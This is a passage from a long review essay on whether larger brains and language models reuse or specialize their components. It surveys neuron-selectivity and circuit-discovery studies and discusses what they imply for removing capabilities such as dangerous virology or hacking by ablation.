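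Apparent reuse can also come from copies. *Duplications and domain generality* suggests that many mechanisms that seem to serve all domains are collections of specialized local copies, one for each domain. Rozin's commentary describes how such copies might evolve, when the genetic program for building a circuit in one part of the brain also runs in another part. The two adders in Csordás and colleagues' networks were duplicates of this kind, and a larger network has more room for such duplicates.

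### What happens as brains get larger

Very small nervous systems contain clear cases of reuse. In a crab, a cluster of about 30 neurons controls two rhythms, one for chewing food in the stomach and one for moving it further along, and researchers have identified a neuron that takes part in both. Niven and Chittka, who describe this case, suggest that reuse may be more common in small brains because they have few neurons, short distances between them and strong pressure to save energy. This matches the argument from capacity, but they give examples without measuring a trend across brain sizes. Their single neurons also can't be compared directly with Anderson's regions of ten million neurons.

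For larger brains, the main argument is about wiring. Suppose a brain has n neurons and each connects to a fraction p of the others. The number of connections is then about

pn².

A brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many connections to keep p, the fraction of neuron pairs that are connected, the same. If each neuron instead kept the same number of connections, p would fall by a factor of 100. James Ringo made this argument in *Neuronal Interconnection as a Function of Brain Size* (1991). He concluded that larger brains can't keep their neurons as thoroughly connected as smaller brains do, so they should be more specialized, with groups of neurons that work mostly with each other.

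Distance adds to the problem because a brain with 1,000 times the volume is about ten times as wide, so signals take longer to cross it unless the fibres become thicker, which takes up more space. Anderson cites work by Christopher Cherniak and colleagues showing that the 57 areas of a cat's cortex are arranged so that the total length of the connections between them is nearly as short as possible. The need to limit wiring therefore seems to shape the layout of a brain.

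Comparisons between species give approximate scaling relations. Grey matter contains most of the cortex's neurons, and white matter consists of the long fibres that connect them. In 2000, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found that across mammals the volume of white matter W rises faster than the volume of grey matter G:

W ∝ G^1.23

Mark Changizi and Shinsuke Shimojo estimated in *Parcellation and Area-Area Connectivity as a Function of Neocortex Size* (2005) that the number of cortical areas A rises much more slowly, roughly as the cube root of grey matter:

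A ∝ G^(1/3)

A cortex with 1,000 times the grey matter would thus have nearly 5,000 times the white matter but only about ten times as many areas, each about 100 times as large on average. Most of the growth makes areas larger rather than adding new ones.

The neuroanatomist Jon Kaas reaches a similar conclusion by comparing species. Small-brained mammals have perhaps 20 cortical areas, and humans may have as many as 200. He argues that larger brains handle the connection problem by adding areas, keeping more connections local and giving the two hemispheres different functions.

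A brain with more areas could still reuse each of them for many tasks, as Anderson's data suggest for humans, because anatomists distinguish areas by structure and connections. Yaniv Assaf and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 123 mammal species and found that overall connectivity was about the same regardless of brain size, which complicates the claim that large brains are less connected. Species with fewer connections between the hemispheres had more within them. But the scans show bundles of fibres between regions rather than connections between individual neurons, so the result is compatible with Ringo's prediction that each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others in larger brains.

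### Whether transformers have a wiring cost

A transformer has no close equivalent to the burden that long connections place on a brain. Its heads and neurons pass information through the residual stream, so a neuron in layer 3 can influence layer 40 with the same weights it uses to influence layer 4. Moving data between the many chips that run a large model takes time, but the training loss doesn't include that time.

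Connections also don't become sparser as a standard transformer grows. Each neuron has a weight for every dimension of the residual stream, so doubling the width doubles the number of connections per neuron. Training may set many of these weights close to zero, but it doesn't have to. If large brains are more specialized because connecting all their neurons to each other is impractical, that is no reason to expect the same of large transformers.

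Béna and Goodman's results are consistent with this, since their modules specialized strongly only when very few connections ran between them. Unlike a wiring cost, the usual penalty on large weights treats near and distant connections alike, and Lippl and Lindsey showed that it can favour sharing features between tasks.

One constraint in a transformer does resemble distance. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so a mechanism in layer 30 can't supply a result to layer 10 while the model is processing the same token. If the model needs a skill at both depths, it may have to learn that skill twice. This encourages duplication more than separation between skills.

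### Why damage can mislead

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut showed how a network without modules can produce a double dissociation. His artificial network read words aloud by first working out their meanings. A direct pathway turned a word's letters into a rough version of its meaning, and a clean-up pathway corrected this to the exact meaning. Every word used both pathways.

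The network represented concrete words, such as "chair", with more features of meaning than abstract ones, such as "truth". The clean-up pathway could use these extra features, so the network came to rely on it more for concrete words. Damage to the direct pathway therefore hurt performance on abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway hurt performance on concrete words more. The network had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, though someone who saw only the test scores might infer that it did.

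Plaut also found that results varied widely between random lesions of the same size in the same place. A neuropsychologist studying one unusual patient could therefore find a dissociation that most patients with equivalent damage would not show.

Two functions may be distinct even if no damage separates them. Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, proposes a notion of independence that doesn't require two systems to be separable by damage. Clean separations are also less common in patients than textbook cases suggest. Anderson notes that even some of the most famous patients had several problems besides the one they are known for.

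Researchers can make the same errors when they ablate parts of a language model. Suppose one ablation mainly damages answers about making toxins and another mainly damages answers about ordinary chemistry. The toxin questions might involve rarer words or longer chains of reasoning, and so rely more on one mechanism that both subjects use. An experimenter could rule this out by matching the two sets of questions for difficulty and vocabulary.

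## How single neurons and features change as language models grow

Predictions about size are easier to test in language models than in brains, because researchers can record every neuron in a model and switch off any of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of seven models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned from the same text, so size is the main difference between them.

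### Sparse probes on the Pythia models

A sparse probe uses at most k of the neurons in a layer. If a probe can detect French text with k = 1, a single neuron carries that information, whereas needing k = 100 means the information is spread over many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 features, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people, with k ranging from 256 down to 1.

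Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average. Many factual features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. The neurons for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size, probably because even the smallest model had learned these features. Some simple properties of the text took more neurons in larger models, perhaps because one feature had split into several. For example, a small model might have one neuron for capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and online shouting in all caps. A probe for capital letters then has to read several neurons, though each is more specialized.

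Gurnee and colleagues also switched off single neurons that seemed to respond only to one kind of text. Removing a French neuron from the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8%, while removing one from the largest raised it by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons and the increase was 40 times smaller, so French may depend on a similar fraction of the neurons in both. Testing one neuron per model is weak evidence for that, but the result does show that a neuron can respond very selectively to one kind of text without being critical for predicting it.

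It is also hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the probe's test data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity in ordinary text. Most of the rest came from section headings.

### Neurons that recur in different models

Probing requires a researcher to decide in advance which features to look for. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoided this by looking for "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in independently trained models. If two models develop a neuron with nearly the same responses, the neuron probably reflects something in the training text rather than an accident of one training run.

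To find these neurons, they ran about 10 million tokens of text through two models of similar size and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as a match only if each was the other's closest counterpart. They repeated this with larger and larger models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of matched neurons R followed a power law in the total number of neurons N:

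R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so their share of all neurons falls to about 40% of its value in the smaller model.

To separate the effect of size from that of training, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models. The models in each pair had the same size and training recipe but different random seeds. Every model in the table had been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

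| Parameters | Neurons | Matched neurons | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent here was 0.68, which is good evidence that size itself drives the trend, although the control included only models far smaller than those in use today. Untrained models produced few matches and no consistent increase with size, so the matching procedure does not create the trend.

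The matched neurons also became more selective. A neuron's output makes some tokens more likely and others less, and Dravid and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's effect was on a few tokens. This concentration rose with model size among matched neurons but stayed near zero among the rest. They found a similar split in image models, where they asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether the images that most activated a neuron shared one visual feature.

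The matched neurons also responded to different kinds of text as models grew. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most strongly activated each matched neuron and sorted them by type of document. In larger Pythia models, a larger share of the passages came from code and mathematics, and a smaller share from general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models learned from the same mixture of text, so the shift did not come from larger models seeing more code. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such shift.

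A single matched neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could identify the JavaScript functions in a collection covering six programming languages, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. Dravid and colleagues did not test whether the model could still write JavaScript without the matched neuron.

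Switching off all 2,672 matched neurons at once in a 160-million-parameter model, about 7% of its neurons, damaged its predictions far more than switching off the same number of other neurons in the same layers. The matched neurons are clearly important, but this test doesn't show that removing a few of them would disable one ability and spare the rest.

The trend may also depend on how developers train a model. The image model DINOv3 showed no clear increase in matched neurons with size, unlike its predecessor DINOv2. Dravid and colleagues suspect the reason is an extra constraint that DINOv3's training places on intermediate representations.

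### A model of which features get their own neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by importance, with r = 1 the most important, and assume importance falls as r^−β, with β > 1. Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ, which compares its contribution to its best neuron with everything else that affects that neuron. A score of 3 means the feature accounts for three quarters of the variation in the neuron's activity.

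The network chooses the scores that maximize

Σᵣ r^−β log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN.

The logarithm means that making a clean neuron cleaner helps less than cleaning up a noisy one. The limit κN, where κ is a constant, says that the total amount of isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons. As in Scherlis and colleagues' budget, the best allocation gives every feature with some isolation the same marginal benefit. This leads to

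sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and 0 for the rest.

Substituting this into the limit shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features clean enough to match across models grows at the same rate, so an exponent of 0.6 means β is about 1.67.

Suppose the cutoff is at rank 1,000. If the number of neurons increases tenfold, the cutoff moves to about rank 4,000. The isolation score of the feature at rank 1,000 rises from 0 to 9, which means the feature accounts for 90% of the variation in its best neuron. A feature at rank 10,000 still has no isolation, and the cutoff would reach it only with about 46 times the original number of neurons.

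The power law alone supports this explanation only weakly, because Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately and almost any exponent below 1 would fit. The growing gap in selectivity, which the model also predicts, supports it better. But the model assumes that a network always has more features to represent than neurons. If large language models eventually run out of useful features, as Guo and colleagues' small networks did, less important features could become isolated sooner than the model predicts.

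### Selective neurons for languages but not for subjects

A neuron may respond mainly to code without being necessary for programming. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) tested both selectivity and damage in three models trained to follow instructions, comparing four academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) with four types of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and code).

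A neuron's score for a subject is its average activity on that subject divided by the sum of its averages across all four. A neuron with no preference would score 25% for each. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed 60% for any subject, and 99% of them stayed below 39%. Yet a probe could identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. When the same test used languages and code instead of subjects, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed 60%.

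They then switched off the 2% of neurons that most favoured each type of text, measured the damage in nats, and subtracted the damage caused by switching off the same number of random neurons. One nat of damage means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 250,880 | 229,376 | 458,752 |
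| Share above 60% for a language or code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average damage to the target (nats) | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Average damage to the other three (nats) | −0.012 | −0.060 | 0.006 |
| Change in maths score without the code neurons (points) | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |

Removing the neurons for a language or for code did, on average, about 37 or more times as much damage to the target as to the others. In Mistral-7B, for example, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 nats on English. For subjects, the ratio was at most 2.4. Armstrong and colleagues call the subject damage matrices flat, which is a little strong for a ratio of 2.4.

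Removing the code neurons barely affected predictions of ordinary text in English, Spanish or Chinese, but it cut scores on a test of mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points (last row of the table). Although the problems are in English, solving them depended more on the code neurons than on the English ones in every model. The main matrix has no column for mathematics, so it looks clean despite this effect.

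Damage to the target rises with parameter count, which Armstrong and colleagues interpret as larger models relying more heavily on their selective neurons. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three models come from three developers, who trained them on different data, and the 3-billion-parameter model has fewer neurons than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The share of selective neurons does not rise with size. The increase in damage does not contradict the French neuron result, because Gurnee and colleagues removed one neuron from each model, while Armstrong and colleagues removed a fixed percentage.

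The paper is also inconsistent about how concentrated the damage is. According to its list of contributions, removing 2% of neurons causes about 94% of the maximum damage for all languages and models, but the average in its detailed results is 72%. In Mistral-7B, removing 2% of neurons did 92% as much damage to Chinese as removing 20%, so the 94% figure may describe the more concentrated cases.

The mechanisms are sparse but not very local. The Spanish and Chinese neurons lie mostly in the final layers, but the English and code neurons are spread through the whole model. Within a layer, selective neurons are so scattered that every block of 128 neighbouring neurons contained at least one.

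Armstrong and colleagues argue that selective neurons form where the training text already falls into groups with different tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on one mostly doesn't change the weights used for the other. Questions about cells and questions about differential equations are both in academic English, so training on them updates many of the same weights. This is plausible, but the experiment compared finished models and did not vary the training text. It also measured damage differently, using prediction error for languages and multiple-choice accuracy for subjects.

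The selectivity measure could also miss neurons with very narrow roles, because it averages over all the text in a subject. Suppose a neuron has a background activity of 0.05 and jumps to about 5 on one biomedical token in a thousand. Its average is 0.055 on biomedicine and 0.05 on each other subject, so its biomedical share is only 27%, even though it responds strongly only to biomedical tokens. Finding no neurons for biomedicine as a whole therefore doesn't rule out neurons for particular viruses or toxins.

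### Features shared between languages

The best-known evidence that larger models reuse more features also comes from languages. Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model, using paragraphs translated between English, French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and much higher in the middle layers. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, most noticeably for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese, so similar spelling can't explain the difference.

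Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ in training as well as size. Better or longer training can evidently increase the sharing of neurons between languages without adding parameters. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, searched 20 open models for neurons whose removal noticeably changed the output for a given language, then separated those that mattered for all six languages tested from the rest. The ratio of shared to language-specific neurons rose steadily from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, which are successive generations of about the same size.

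Languages also come to share neurons within a single training run. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed neurons for 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", through the training of the multilingual BLOOM models. The neurons that best indicated a concept differed between languages early in training and increasingly coincided later. When the researchers took a trained model and activated the neurons they had identified for a concept from Spanish text, the model produced English text about that concept.

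Riemenschneider and Frank attribute this to limited capacity, which forces a model to merge its separate versions of a concept. If capacity were the only reason, larger models should share less, but the pattern appeared in BLOOM models with both 560 million and 7 billion parameters, and Anthropic's larger model shared more. These results fit the other reason for sharing, that it lets a model learn from fewer examples even when it has plenty of neurons.

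Later comparisons suggest that a model's features depend heavily on its family. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines five models and reports that Gemma shares about 90% of its features between languages. In the two Qwen models, the shared fraction instead rises with depth, in nearly the same way in both. Researchers who compare a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore mistake a difference in design or training for an effect of size.

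The finding that languages share features is compatible with their clean damage matrices. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found very similar features across languages, followed by language-specific steps that turn the result into words. This fits with Armstrong and colleagues' Spanish and Chinese neurons being in the final layers. Removing these neurons could stop a model from writing Chinese while leaving most of what it learned from Chinese text in place.

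### What this implies for virology and hacking

Dangerous virology is more like a subject than a language, since it is written in the same English as ordinary biology and shares much of its vocabulary. Text about growing a pathogen, for example, looks a lot like text about growing a harmless microbe. Armstrong and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a probe could often detect virology, but that removing the neurons most active on it would also damage the model's abilities in other areas of biology.

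Larger models may still develop neurons for narrower topics, such as one family of viruses. Under Dravid and colleagues' model, the size at which this happens depends on how useful the topic is for predicting the training text. At an exponent of 0.6, a language model would need about 2,000 times as many neurons before a feature ranked 100 times further down than the current cutoff began to get its own neuron. Even then, that neuron might hold only a fact about a virus and not the skill of working with one.

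Hacking is a different case because code does have selective neurons, and matched neurons increasingly respond to code as models grow. But these neurons distinguish code from prose, not attacks from ordinary programming. Even programming languages can be hard to separate from one another. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that neurons specific to C# or Java are hard to find because those languages resemble several others. In CodeLlama 7B, only English had clearly effective neurons of its own. Attacking and repairing software should be even harder to separate because they draw on much of the same skill. A developer could disable hacking by removing all the code neurons, but the model would also lose ordinary programming and much of its mathematics.

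If a model represents a virus or a software flaw with the same features in English and Chinese, removing those features should weaken the harmful capability in both languages, while removing only English-specific features could leave it available in Chinese. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of features in the Qwen models, reports that features for toxic language are partly shared. Some features that indicate toxic text are common to several languages, mainly in the middle layers, and features found in English help detect toxic text in other languages. The overlap varies between pairs of languages, so a developer who removed a harmful capability using English examples would still need to test for it in other languages.

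## How circuits for whole tasks change as language models grow

Even a simple task takes many neurons and attention heads working together. Two tasks could share most of these components even if each has a few selective neurons of its own. Researchers check for this overlap by finding a circuit for each task and comparing the circuits.

### How researchers find a circuit

Most methods start from pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" shows which verb the model is more likely to produce.

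In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the first prompt but gives one neuron the activation it has on the second. If the model's preference for "are" falls, that neuron helps choose the verb. The test is direct but slow. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of runs grows with the number of prompts times the number of parts tested. A model with 32 billion parameters can have nearly 1.8 million neurons, so testing each one on 1,000 prompts would take about 1.8 billion runs.

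Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to find circuits with only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how each internal value affects the output. For neuron i, the estimate is

scoreᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂L/∂zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the first prompt, zᵢ′ is its activation on the second, and L is the preference for "are". The last term, the gradient, is how much L changes per unit of change in the activation. The figures below are invented.

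| Neuron | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 scores highly because it responds to the plural and affects the verb. Neuron 2 scores low because it responds to the plural without affecting the verb, and neuron 3 scores low because it behaves the same on both prompts, despite its strong effect on the verb. The researcher combines the scores from many pairs of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. This leaves out neuron 3, even though it might be essential for producing any verb at all.

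The same calculation works for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

The formula assumes that L changes at a constant rate between the two activations. If neuron 1's gradient instead fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.2, its true effect would be 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. When Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects in a small model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation and were about twice as large as the exact effects. Even so, on two of three tasks the estimates recovered hand-mapped circuits better than ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output.

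Later methods try to reduce the error. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a different rule for tracing influence back through the layers. But *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cautions that accurate scores for single parts don't guarantee an accurate circuit, because parts can interact. So researchers also test the circuit as a whole, by disabling it or corrupting everything outside it.

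### Similar algorithms and larger circuits

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison across model sizes, used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

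The models with at least 160 million parameters solved this task in much the same way. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name. There were small differences. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that detects repeats in the larger models.

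Larger models tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues defined each circuit as the smallest set of edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. The number of components in the circuit correlated with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, but these come from only a few models. Larger models also have more components overall, so a circuit can gain components while making up a smaller share of the model.

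The parts of a circuit also changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, and other heads took over while performance stayed steady. A developer who had located a circuit might therefore have to find it again after further training.

All four tasks were easy enough for small models to do, and all the models came from one family. Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might show different trends. Their results show how each task's circuit changes with model size, but not how much the circuits for different tasks have in common.

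### Four kinds of task in large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues compared circuits between tasks on a much larger scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They ran attribution patching on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, counting only those that supported the correct answer.

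They measured the overlap between two tasks' circuits by dividing the number of neurons in both circuits by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they disabled one task's neurons, accuracy on another task fell by an average of 25.9 points if the tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points if they didn't.

Language was the most separable domain. Disabling the neurons for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks in other domains by less than half a point. The corresponding drops for social reasoning were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mechanisms were sparse and fairly specialized but not confined to separate layers. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although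 language also used early ones.

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which could explain some of the overlap in their neurons. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, the groups matched the four domains much less closely than when they grouped the tasks by shared neurons. Sharing a domain still helped predict two tasks' neuron overlap after adjusting for prompt similarity, but it helped less when the adjustment used the measure that best captured sentence meaning.

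The averages for each model show no clear trend with size. They differ slightly from the overall averages, apparently because the overall averages weight each pair of tasks equally and some models could not do every task.

| Model | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 23.5 | 3.8 |
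| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4% | 2.6% | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.9% | 2.3% | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.7% | 3.3% | 18.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.2% | 3.5% | 25.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Large-123B | 12.5% | 2.9% | 23.1 | 2.7 |

The two Qwen models come from the same generation, so comparing them is the closest to a controlled comparison here. The larger one had slightly more overlap within and across domains, and the pattern of damage was nearly the same. The larger Mistral model looks somewhat more modular than the smaller one, but the company released them at different times and may have trained them differently.

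Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Its circuits for language were separate from the rest, but its circuits for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from each other. GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, but it is also much older, has had no training to follow instructions and can't do most of the reasoning tasks. It usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so there was little for attribution patching to detect. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular pattern depends on competence at the tasks. The comparison can't show whether size matters apart from competence, because size, competence and training all changed together.

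### How much a clean removal would cost

The loss of 25.9 points overstates what a developer could achieve by deleting the same neurons. Han and colleagues disabled a neuron by giving it the activation it has on the prompt with the opposite answer, which pushes the model towards a mistake. In Qwen2.5-32B, doing this to the formal-reasoning neurons lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting them to zero lowered it by only 6.2 points. The damage to other domains also shrank, to 0.7 points, so the damage was still concentrated in formal tasks, but the model kept most of its ability to do them.

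A developer could disable more neurons, but the damage then spreads. The table shows the overlap and losses as Han and colleagues enlarged the circuits. The overlap is averaged over all six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, using activations from the opposite prompt.

| Share of neurons in each circuit | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
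|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but this explains only a small part of the change. Two sets that each contain a random 5% of the same pool of neurons would overlap by about 2.6%, compared with the 10.2% observed. The most important neurons for a task are thus fairly specialized, while the many less important ones are more often shared. Whether the task counts as separable therefore depends on how much of the ability must be removed.

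### Shared components and specific neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) got opposite results from the same models when they changed the size of the parts they compared. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

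When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to that task. For a typical example, 88.6% of the parts used came from the task's circuit. But disabling a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. When the circuits were found with RelP instead of EAP-IG, the gap was 5.4 points.

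When circuits were built from single neurons, the gap rose to 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. These circuits were specific but not consistent, since only about 4% of the neurons used for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from features gave much the same result.

MLP blocks account for much of the difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks were MLP blocks. Each block in that model contains about 8,000 neurons, so disabling a whole block can damage two tasks even if they depend on different neurons within it.

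There were exceptions at both levels. Disabling the components that appeared in the circuit for addition but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on other tasks. Disabling the neuron circuit for completing a sentence with the right name left accuracy unchanged, so the search had not found neurons that the task needed.

The low consistency of neuron circuits would make a harmful capability harder to remove. A developer who searched for neurons using one set of dangerous questions might stop the model from answering those questions but miss the neurons it uses to answer others.

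### Different circuits for the same task

Two circuits can differ even when the model is doing the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by keeping the task fixed and varying only the frequency of the words. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the original five again, and the model had to produce the target. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, from rarer to more common, and a fifth mixed the bands.

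One study used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models, repeating each extraction three times with new examples. In the smallest model, 73.7% of a circuit's edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, compared with 27.2% in the largest. By this measure, larger models seem to have more specialized circuits for rare and common words.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the extra edges did anything specific to their own band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one of them, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others:

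transfer = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition.

In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer of 97%. Edges that looked specific to rare words raised accuracy on common words nearly as much.

| Parameters | Edges common to all five conditions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 73.7% | 81.4% |
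| 160 million | 50.7% | 92.6% |
| 410 million | 36.4% | 96.4% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 94.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 27.2% | 97.0% |

Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If several routes through a network can carry the same information, the one ACDC keeps depends on its examples. Repeated extractions from the same frequency band support this. About 70% of the edges appeared in all three extractions in the smallest model, compared with 21 to 27% in the largest. Yet circuits from different extractions worked equally well.

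The skill could still be removed despite the redundant routes. Disabling a whole circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the rest. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's performance. The alternative routes therefore seem to depend on a shared set of edges, which would be a better target for removal than edges found with only one set of prompts.

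The test can detect real specialization. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling one from memory. They first confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. In a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, circuits for different word frequencies again differed but transferred well.

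The trend with size is less certain than it looks in the table. Most of the rise in transfer occurs between the two smallest models. The 70-million-parameter model got only 30 to 67% of the copying problems right, while the others got at least 92.9%. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million-parameter one, and about an eighth as many edges. Its circuits had slightly more edges in common than the 410-million-parameter model's did, so the number of available edges may matter more than the number of parameters.

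### Why the results differ

The results of Han and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Li and Subramani mostly because of differences in the size of the parts compared. Both studies found specificity when they compared neurons. Li and Subramani's models had at most 4 billion parameters, so neurons can be specific even in models smaller than those Han and colleagues studied.

Two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently, as Ritchie and Carruthers argued about brain regions. Comparing the connections between components, called edges, can therefore reveal a separation that comparing whole components would miss. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared edges in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found that arithmetic and language used largely separate circuits. Counting edges also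 makes it easier to mistake redundant routes for specialization, so a difference in edges is convincing only if the circuits also fail to work for each other's tasks. Kisako and colleagues tested this and found little transfer between language and arithmetic.

How separable capabilities appear also depends on how broadly they are grouped. Grammar and arithmetic require different computations, whereas the academic subjects that Armstrong and colleagues compared differ mostly in content, and they found no neurons clearly selective for particular subjects. Han and colleagues grouped all code tasks with arithmetic and logic. Their results suggest that a developer could damage a model's coding more than its grammar, but they didn't test whether finding a flaw in software is separable from repairing it. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the neuron circuits for easy and hard science questions overlapped,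 and those for dangerous and harmless biology questions may overlap just as much.

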